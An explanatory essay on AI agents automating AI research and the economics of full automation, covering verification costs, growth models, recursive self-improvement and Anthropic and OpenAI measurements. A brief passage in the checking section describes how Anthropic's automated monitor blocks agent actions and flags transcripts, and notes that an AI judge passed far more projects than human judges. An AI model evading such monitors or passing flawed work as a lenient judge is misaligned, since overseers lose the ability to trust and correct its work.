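Anthropic has begun to publish figures about its own agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. At the illustrative rate of 20 workers per chip, they would need 1,500 chips, a small number for a leading AI company. Either real agents use far more computing power than the illustration assumes, or something other than chips limits how many agents the company can use.

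Those 30,000 agents probably did not each do one person's job. Claude led 26 per cent of the research and development work, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

Outsiders can't easily work out how much such a fleet speeds up research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the question with access to internal evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

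OpenAI has run thousands of agents in parallel on open problems in mathematics. Its researchers found that agents in training easily fall into working independently instead of dividing the problem. Imas and colleagues report that one of these researchers, Noam Brown, credits coordination between agents with less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs in frontier AI. Most of the benefit so far seems to come from better individual agents, with people deciding what the group should do.

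Some companies are reorganising around that division of labour. Infobae reports that Microsoft offered voluntary departures to 60,000 employees, a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that he wanted the people who stayed to direct agents, and that he was not trying to replace jobs one by one.

### Errors that every copy shares

A bookkeeper who gets a tax rule wrong makes mistakes for a few clients. If a model gets the rule wrong, every copy may make the same mistake on the same day. The developer can correct every copy with one update, but only after somebody notices the mistake.

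Copies are also poor at catching each other's mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses one error in ten. Three reviewers whose mistakes are independent would all miss the same error only once in a thousand. If they are copies with the same blind spots, all three could miss the same one in ten, and the second and third reviews would add expense and confidence without catching more errors. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they can get different instructions, evidence and tools. Using models from several developers should help too, though many of them have learned from much the same text.

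Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that, for this reason, using AI to check AI creates false confidence. They don't measure this effect, but the Remote Labor Index provides some evidence for it. When an AI judge replaced the index's human judges, it passed nearly three times as many of one model's projects as they had.

### The cost of checking

If copies can't be trusted to check each other, people have to do some of the checking. Catalini and colleagues think this will become the main limit on what AI adds to the economy. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying that an agent did it properly, which depends on human time. They divide work into four zones:

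- The safe industrial zone contains work that is cheap to automate and that people can afford to check.
- The runaway risk zone contains work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check.
- The human artisan zone contains work that is hard to automate but that people can check.
- The pure tacit zone contains work that people can neither automate nor check.

The first popular uses of generative AI were safe in that people could check the output quickly. A person can tell within seconds whether a picture looks right or a few lines of code run, but needs much longer to tell whether a two-hundred-page safety case is sound.

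If a person needs six minutes to check an hour of a digital worker's output, one full-time checker can keep up with ten digital workers who each work forty hours a week. The 84 million workers in the illustration would then need 8.4 million checkers. Buying ten times as many chips would not help unless the controller also found ten times as many checkers. If checking took only 36 seconds per hour of output, one checker could keep up with a hundred workers.

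Anthropic automates most of the monitoring of its agents, so it doesn't need thousands of human monitors. An online monitor checks the agents' actions before they take effect. It analysed over a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, Mint reports. A separate system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people review about 50 of the most serious cases. But this monitoring is meant to catch dangerous behaviour and could miss a harmless-looking experiment with a wrong conclusion, so researchers still have to judge the results.

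Catalini and colleagues go further and say that society's capacity for verification strictly caps the value people can get from AI, which seems too strong. Programs can test code, and a proof checker can confirm a mathematical proof without missing the errors a language model might miss, although someone still has to make sure the test or theorem is the right one. Employers don't check everything human staff do, either. They sample the work, rely on reputation and buy insurance against the rest. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect a market in guarantees for what agents do. Checking is likely to be a severe limit where mistakes are serious and slow to appear, as in bridge design or medicine.

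Companies may also choose not to check their agents' work. A firm that uses unverified agents keeps the savings, while much of the harm when something goes wrong may fall on customers or the public. Competition then pushes more careful firms to skip the checks too. Skipping them makes a controller less dependent on other people, but the controller then doesn't know what the workforce has done.

Meanwhile, the supply of competent checkers could shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing the simpler parts first. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which junior employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by 7.7 to 19 per cent, while senior employment held steady or rose. A law firm that gives agents all the work its trainees used to do may save money for years, but once its partners retire, it may have nobody who can spot the flaws in a plausible contract.

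## How full automation changes economic growth

Checking AI's work could hold up an enormous digital workforce, and other tasks may too. Automating almost every task affects growth very differently from automating all of them, so it matters whether any of these bottlenecks remain.

### Tasks that need each other

Economists often describe production as a set of tasks. A restaurant, for example, has to buy food, cook it, serve it and wash up. If a machine cooked every meal instantly, the restaurant could still serve only as many meals as its waiters could carry. Serving would be a weak link, a task that limits total output because production cannot do without it.

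How tightly a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It measures how much more of one task firms use when its price falls relative to the others. If σ is 0.5 and the relative price of cooking falls by 10 per cent, firms use only about 5 per cent more cooking relative to everything else, so cooking takes a smaller share of their spending than before. If σ were above 1, they would use so much more cooking that its share would rise. Tasks that need each other have a σ below 1. If all tasks are equally important, total output is:

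Y = (average of yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Y is total output, yᵢ is the amount done of task i, and the average runs over all tasks. When σ is 0.5, both exponents are −1 and output is the harmonic mean of the amounts done. Average speed works the same way on a journey of ten equally long stages that take an hour each. If five stages became instantaneous, the journey would still take five hours, so the average speed would only double.

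The Gradient's 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives a similar example. An economy that produces just think-pieces and buildings might only double in size if writing became a hundred times faster, because think-pieces can't replace buildings.

### From most tasks to all of them

Suppose machines take over a share β (beta) of the tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them, while the people who used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones.

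1. At the start, L people divide their work evenly among all the tasks. In suitable units, the amount of each task is L, and so is total output.
2. Machines then do the share β without limit. The exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, and an infinite amount raised to a negative power is zero, so these tasks count as zeros in the average.
3. The people move to the remaining share, 1 − β, and the amount of each remaining task rises from L to L/(1 − β).
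4. The average is now (1 − β) × (L/(1 − β))^((σ − 1)/σ). Raising it to the power σ/(σ − 1) gives total output:

Y = L × (1 − β)^(1/(σ − 1))

The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5, if nobody changes task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 27 | 10 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 720 | 100 |

American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, multiplying it by about 20. Automating 90 per cent of tasks could raise output by more than that. But in each case output is still a finite multiple of L, so even with 99 per cent of tasks automated, it would halve if half the people stopped working.

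At β = 1 the formula no longer applies, because people no longer limit any task. Output then depends on the stock of machines, and machines can make more machines. If an economy invests 20 per cent of its output, loses 5 per cent of its capital to wear each year, and needs $2.50 of capital to produce $1 a year, its capital grows by 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. Output grows at the same rate for as long as there is enough land and energy. That is no faster than ordinary growth, but the rate would be 11 per cent if the machines became twice as productive, and 75 per cent if they became ten times as productive. Each improvement in the machines raises the growth rate itself under full automation, whereas in an economy that still needs people, better machines eventually stop adding much.

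### Unlimited software

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the slides for a talk, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) makes the case for caution. He calculates that unlimited software would make Americans just 2 per cent richer, because software makes up about 2 per cent of GDP.

He takes the example from a model he built with Christopher Tonetti. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) supposes that some tasks accounting for a share s of GDP become unlimited and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 1.02 when s is 0.02 and σ is 0.5. The exponent is smaller than in the table's first two columns because the people who did those tasks don't take up other work. If people had done all the work in those tasks and then moved to other work, the gain would be about 4 per cent instead of 2.

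The example is also about tasks that software already does. General AI would take over work that firms now pay people to do, which accounts for a far larger share of GDP. Jones and Tonetti consider this case as well. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they suppose that half of that pays for cognitive work that AI could do in unlimited amounts. With σ at 0.3, output rises by only about 18 per cent. The gain would be closer to 48 per cent if all the displaced office workers could do manual work as well as the people already doing it, and the two groups had earned the same pay.

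The result is very sensitive to σ. The same cognitive automation, again with nobody moving, raises output by half if σ is 0.5 and more than triples it if σ is 0.75. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 because most studies find that firms don't easily replace labour with capital, and those estimates should be an upper limit on how easily one task can replace another.

They also point to computers, which are now everywhere. A chip has some 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of income that American businesses pay for computing fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. We would expect this if σ is below 1, since firms then spend a smaller share on something as it becomes abundant. This is good evidence about computers that did particular tasks, but a computer that could do any task might be different, because firms could use it on the weak links.

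### Seventy years of automation

Most of Jones and Tonetti's paper is about how much past automation contributed to growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that additional workers and capital don't explain. They study the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023, along with farming and four industries.

No official statistics record which tasks machines did in each decade, so the researchers asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in the private business sector in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023.

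A firm usually replaces a worker when a machine can do the task for the same cost, so it saves nothing at first. The savings come as the machine improves. A payroll computer that cost as much as the clerks in its first year might cost a tenth as much ten years later, while a new clerk would be hardly any faster than the old one. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

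They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87 per cent of TFP growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become very good at a third of the tasks, but the other two-thirds would have held the economy back.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The figure of 87 per cent falls to 57 per cent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 per cent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. If tasks moved to machines at only half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the machines' 3.6-point advantage almost vanishes, and Jones and Tonetti report no figure for lost growth in that case. They warn in their draft that the numbers may change, and they already have. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, put automation's share of past growth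 at "around half".

### Two projections

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to project growth in two scenarios. In one, machines improve at the rate they have across the whole private sector, and in the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Continuation of the past | Computer industry everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' improvement, compared with people's | 3.6 points a year faster | 9.5 points a year faster |
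| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its earlier trend in 2060 | Without limit by about 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Growth speeds up in both projections because automation helps people find new ideas, which lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti regard them as extremes. Growth without limit is a mathematical result, and a real economy would run short of land, energy or minerals first. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the faster projection reaches 13 per cent by 2040.

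Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people must always do some of them, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or running a kindergarten class, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the slower projection, however, both cases look the same for the next 75 years, so ordinary growth in the 2030s would not show which one the economy was heading for.

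In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks the model is a sensible account of past automation but gives several reasons AI could break the pattern. In the model, each new idea raises productivity across all tasks according to a fixed formula, but in practice a weak link is expensive, so companies have a strong reason to direct research at it. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the number of people.

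Coey offers no replacement model, but *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports the point about weak links. The paper describes an economy in which machines learn tasks from data, and finds conditions under which every task is eventually automated even though the tasks depend on each other. Machines become productive at the next task as quickly as they improve at the ones they already do. Automating every task could still take a very long time.

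The blog Bayesian Investor predicts faster growth, of at least 30 per cent by 2040. It argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, and that this will happen soon because AI now learns in a general way, whereas Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023. The forecast depends heavily on robots matching a typical human worker around 2030. If they don't, physical tasks will still need people, and the slower projection looks more plausible.

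### Wages when machines can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that general AI already exists. He assumes that computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, including physical work through machines they control, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council at Anthropic.

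He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or delivering food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which might include crafts and live performance. He proves that computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people because it isn't valuable enough to justify the computing power.

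If all work is of the bottleneck kind, output eventually becomes:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Before full automation, production needs both people and computers. Afterwards, computers can do all the work, so what people produce adds to what computers produce. Total output is A(Q + H), where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. As Q grows, output comes to grow at the same rate as Q, whatever people do.

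Wages follow from the same formula. Suppose that replacing a nurse takes 2,000 hours of computing a year and that each hour produces $20 worth of output. The nurse then earns $40,000 a year, the cost of the computing that could replace her. If adding computers makes the economy a hundred times larger, she still earns $40,000. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), which is half when Q equals H and 1 per cent when Q is 99 times H. As Q keeps growing, labour's share approaches zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power.

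Human labour would not lose most of its value as soon as somebody built a general system. The loss could take a while because computing capacity is limited. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second and that the world's chips could perform about 10^21 in 2023. By those figures, all the chips together had the capacity of between a thousand and a million brains, though the stock has grown since then.

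Restrepo also concludes that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could withdraw to an area without AI and produce what they used to. Individual workers could still lose a lot. He also notes that the argument fails if the group needs something else that is scarce, such as land, because it would have to outbid the companies running the computers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by over 18 per cent a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute the gains.

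Before full automation, wages can rise. Jones points out that there are more radiologists now than in 2016, and they earn more, even though the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that year that hospitals should stop training them. Reading scans is only part of the job, and when a machine speeds up one part, the rest becomes more valuable. Drivers have less protection, because a self-driving car does nearly all of their job.

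Jones and Tonetti predict explosive growth once every task is automated, while Restrepo does not. Their predictions differ mostly because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas Jones and Tonetti let a richer economy invest more in capital and research, so its machines improve faster as it grows. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how quickly people and robots could build chip factories and power stations.

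*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) challenges the assumption that computers can do everything. It shows that if there is one essential physical task that computers can't do at any cost, human labour remains necessary however much computing power there is. The first formula then applies again, with β below 1.

### A workforce that doubles every year

Cunningham, whose thought experiment begins with 100 million human-equivalents that double in number every year, puts them into the standard textbook equation:

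Y = T × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

T is total factor productivity, K is capital, and L is labour, which now includes both people and digital workers. The exponents match the shares of income that go to capital and labour. In the equation, a digital worker is a perfect substitute for a person, which is reasonable given his demanding definition of AGI.

If labour doubles each year and capital stays fixed, output grows by 59 per cent a year (a factor of 2^(2/3), or 1.59), not by a third, as Cunningham writes. After five years, labour would have grown 32-fold and output about tenfold. Capital would also grow as people invested the extra output, so Cunningham expects GDP to be roughly doubling every year before long.

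He also overstates the early growth of the workforce. The United States has about 168 million human workers, and he assumes that all the digital workers are there. When the number of digital workers rises from 100 million to 200 million, the total workforce rises from 268 million to 368 million, or 37 per cent. The next year, when digital workers double again, it rises by 54 per cent. Output would then grow by 24 and 34 per cent in those two years, close to his figure of a third, though for a different reason. The total workforce nearly doubles each year only once digital workers greatly outnumber people.

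Correcting the arithmetic does not change his conclusion. Growth of even 24 per cent a year would be unlike anything in the history of a rich country. The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that digital workers can replace people in every task. If there are tasks they can't do, he says, the world has not yet reached AGI as he defines it. That definition is fair, but it leaves open how long an economy might spend with nearly all its tasks automated.

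### Slow adoption, law and a taste for people

Firms may take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electric motors. Cunningham responds by assuming that the economy closes half the gap between actual and possible output every 20 years, or about 3.4 per cent of the gap each year. If possible output doubles every year, actual output still reaches 2.9 times its starting level after five years, because the gap becomes so large that closing even a small part of it adds a lot of output. If possible output grows by 59 per cent a year, actual output rises by 64 per cent over five years, or about 10 per cent a year.

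The weak point is the assumption that firms close the same proportion of the gap however large it becomes. They adopted electricity slowly because they had to build new factories and retrain people, and some of those steps, such as letting concrete set, take just as long when the potential gain is larger. Digital workers could plan the reorganisation, but customers, managers and officials would still need time to agree to it.

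Law can preserve a weak link even when the technology to remove it exists. The Gradient's essay notes that London Underground drivers earn close to twice the national median, although trains have been able to run with less help from drivers, or none, for decades. Housing, energy, transport and health care, all heavily regulated, together account for over a third of American GDP. Cunningham replies that larger potential gains would increase the incentive to evade the rules or move elsewhere. That has not always happened. Nuclear power was once expected to make electricity too cheap to meter, but its share of the world's energy has been flat since the 1990s.

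How much a rule slows growth depends on how much human work it requires. If the law requires a doctor to examine every patient, health care cannot grow much faster than the number of doctors. If it only requires a doctor's signature on a form, one doctor could serve thousands of patients. To keep growth near its historical rate, laws would have to protect a fair amount of human work across many essential industries.

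People may also prefer to buy some things from other people. Cunningham doubts that this preference would matter much, since buyers have spent 200 years replacing local tailors and musicians with catalogues and recordings. Restrepo doubts that parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. Both arguments are reasonable for goods and medicine, but some services consist of human attention, and people want to see humans, not robots, play in the World Cup final.

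Such tastes could slow measured growth considerably. As machine-made goods became almost free, people would spend more of their income on human services, which improve slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it is why haircuts and schooling have become expensive compared with televisions. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) use it in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* to argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". But a country could have modest GDP growth and still produce a thousand times as many machines, so GDP may be the wrong measure of physical leverage.

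### Why many economists expect much less

In one of the lowest estimates, Daron Acemoglu of MIT calculates that AI will raise TFP by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 per cent a year (*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, 2024). His first version gave 0.71 per cent, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. For example, if AI cut costs by 15 per cent on tasks that made up 4.4 per cent of GDP, the gain would be 0.66 per cent. He thinks even 0.66 per cent may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. He estimates that GDP will rise somewhat more, by 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

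Using similar methods, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate that AI could raise annual TFP growth by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. Their estimate is at least seven times Acemoglu's because they assume that firms can profitably automate more tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that his calculation leaves out the most important channels, such as AI's effect on research. Acemoglu estimates what AI much like that of 2024 would do within ten years, and even if he is right, his figure can't be used to predict growth in an economy where machines can do everything.

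Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with a record of accuracy and 401 members of the public about highly capable AI. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, somewhat above official forecasts. The median forecast rose to 3.5 per cent in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists also expected 55 per cent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62 per cent now.

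The Forecasting Research Institute, which led the survey, reports that the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. They expected limited growth partly because of slow adoption, an ageing population and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. They were also very unsure about growth in that scenario, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent. Some added that AI could lower growth by causing a war or a social collapse.

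The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Cunningham finds the forecasts hard to explain, since the rapid scenario is close to his definition of AGI and leaves another 20 years for further progress. One explanation may be that the scenario covers only "most" tasks, and an economist who takes the word literally can expect the remaining tasks to hold growth down. Growth of 3.5 per cent still seems low for a world with robots that can work in any factory, unless law or construction time keeps most of them out. By contrast, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not if AI able to replace most human labour is developed.

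### Early data

AI's effects on jobs have so far been easier to find than its effects on growth, though the job effects are disputed. Junior employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, but Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found similar declines that were not strongly linked to whether employers had adopted AI. Another study found that employment in exposed American industries had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. The overall mix of occupations had hardly changed.

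Studies of individual firms find that AI raises productivity, but nobody has clearly separated its effect on national productivity from ordinary fluctuations. The lack of a clear national effect so far is weak evidence against later acceleration. In Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, income in 2040 is only about 3 per cent above its earlier trend, which would be hard to notice even then.

The share of income that goes to computing may be a better sign. It has fallen since 2000, as it should if computers are plentiful for some tasks but useless for others. By Restrepo's argument, it should rise towards 100 per cent if computers can do everything. The fall appears in Jones and Tonetti's series, which comes from a 2024 release, too early to include most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

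## What changes when AI does the research

Automating research could matter more than automating the same number of hours of bookkeeping, because research can raise the output of tasks that the researchers never do themselves. For example, an engineer who designs a more efficient oven can improve every kitchen that uses it, and the design doesn't wear out. Research on AI can also improve the digital workers who do the research.

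In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). People now call this process recursive self-improvement. Good left out the possibility that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Whether progress explodes or fades depends on how much harder.

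### The idea production function

In 1995 Charles Jones published a formula for how quickly research improves a technology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. With two letters changed, it is:

yearly improvement in A = R^λ × A^(1 − d)

- A is the level of the technology. For AI it is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power.
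- R is research effort.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra effort helps. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as many ideas, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- d is how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, R^λ / A^d. If d is above 0, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. For example, if λ is 1 and d is 2, a field has to quadruple its research effort every time the technology doubles to keep growing at the same rate.

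The return to research, r, is the ratio λ/d. When λ is 1, each doubling of the total research effort to date on a technology multiplies its level by 2^r. So the technology doubles if r is 1 and improves by 41 per cent if r is 0.5.

### Three rounds of AI research

Suppose AI does all the research on AI, using a fixed stock of chips. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows in step with their efficiency. Imagine a laboratory that starts with 1,000 AI researchers and 1,000 researcher-years of past work. Each round of research lasts until the total researcher-years have doubled, and the laboratory then uses what it has learned to run more researchers.

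The first round takes 12 months whatever the value of r. If r is 1.5, efficiency then rises by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.8, and the laboratory can run 2,800 researchers. Doubling the total research effort again requires another 2,000 researcher-years, which they complete in 8.5 months. If r is 0.5, the laboratory can run only 1,400 researchers, and the same work takes 17 months.

| | Time taken, r = 1.5 | Efficiency afterwards | Time taken, r = 0.5 | Efficiency afterwards |
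|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 12 months | 2.8 times the start | 12 months | 1.4 times the start |
| Round 2 | 8.5 months | 8 times | 17 months | 2 times |
| Round 3 | 6 months | 23 times | 24 months | 2.8 times |

Progress speeds up if each doubling of accumulated effort more than doubles the technology's efficiency, and slows down if it less than doubles it. If each doubling of effort exactly doubles efficiency, efficiency keeps doubling every year.

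With r at 1.5, the rounds shrink so fast that an infinite number of them would fit into about 41 months. No real laboratory could do that, so some resource the example leaves out would have to run out first. With r at 0.5, research never stops, but each improvement takes longer than the last unless somebody adds chips or people. AI companies have been adding both quickly, so fast progress up to now doesn't show that r is above 1.

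### How quickly ideas get harder to find

In most industries the return is well below 1. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors studied fields from farming to semiconductors in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but doing so came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI infers from their estimates a return of about 0.3 for the economy as a whole. At that return, doubling all the research ever done would raise output by about 23 per cent.

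Software seems to be closer to the threshold. Epoch AI's earlier estimates for several kinds of software implied that a self-sustaining explosion was about as likely as not, if research needed only researchers' effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r for AI at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has grown about as fast as the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments, with all three roughly tripling each year.

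That estimate could easily be too high or too low. Other researchers they cite put progress as low as 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, or as high as tenfold when they count every stage of training. If effort triples each year, the first figure gives a return of 0.8 and the second 2.1. Effort may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean a lower return unless progress sped up as well.

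### Waiting for experiments

Research also needs computing power for experiments, which the three-round example leaves out. An AI researcher that thinks of a thousand ways to improve a model still has to train models to find out which ways work. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of models.

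If thinking and experiments can't easily replace each other, experiments limit progress, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips gains less and less from extra researchers. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. Epoch AI calculates that if the figure for AI research were similar, an intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research, and the one attempt that Cunningham and colleagues discuss was inconclusive. If the elasticity were 1 or more, experiments would not stop the explosion. Better algorithms should also reduce the compute some experiments need, though this helps less when an idea has to be tried on a very large model.

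Much past progress in algorithms has mainly benefited large models, so a new method might achieve little until its developer had enough chips to use it. Other improvements have a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its use. AI might therefore bring rapid progress on the parts of training it is good at improving, followed by a slowdown as the remaining parts hold it back.

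More capable AI also brings in more revenue, which can pay for the chips needed to make AI more capable still. This second feedback loop is slower than the one through research because chip factories and power stations take time to build. Local opposition can also block construction, as it did for at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026.

### Speeding up one step

AlphaFold has already made it much faster to work out the shape of a protein, but that is only one step in research. If a drug took ten years to develop, including six months on this step, AlphaFold would cut the total to nine and a half years. Somebody still has to decide which disease to work on, design an experiment, notice that a result makes no sense and choose what to try next.

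A system that did all of this would be a researcher rather than a research tool, and it would need to do much more than reason. In Epoch AI's analysis, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett judged that pure reasoning was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The other four included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

AI research involves little of that kind of work, since most experiments run on computers. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, the hardest part to automate may instead be deciding which problems are worth solving, which Anthropic calls "research taste". AI is improving at smaller decisions of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Claude models from 2025 did better half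 the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

AI agents have done less well on whole research projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a new training method and compared the results with a method from a human paper that the models had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best AI attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The comparison used only one paper, presumably a good one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

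### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's index of its own research uses a scale from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. To rate the work, Anthropic examined internal records such as Slack messages. In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, which corresponds to AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint reports that over 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work was at AL5, which would require Claude to find a problem, work out a solution, test it and put it into use.

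The index measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes. If AI leads a quarter of the tasks but people take as long as before on the rest, research may hardly speed up. Anthropic has already run into this problem. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, people could not review it quickly enough, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can work under human direction on well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents are less capable when they work on their own. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's follow-up to the announcement, estimates that between March and October their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight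 hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is a large gain, but people claim much larger ones when asked directly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used its best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The two companies have different models, but how the question is asked probably matters too.

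### Has progress sped up?

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, tried to measure progress itself. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR was confident that computing power had not caused the speedup, and tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. Taken literally, this would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

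The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and the choice of method changes the estimate even more. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so work without clear answers may have sped up less.

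Outsiders can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This is a reasonable concern, but the secrecy also helps Anthropic compete. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may welcome the news that AI is speeding up its own development, even though safety researchers fear it.

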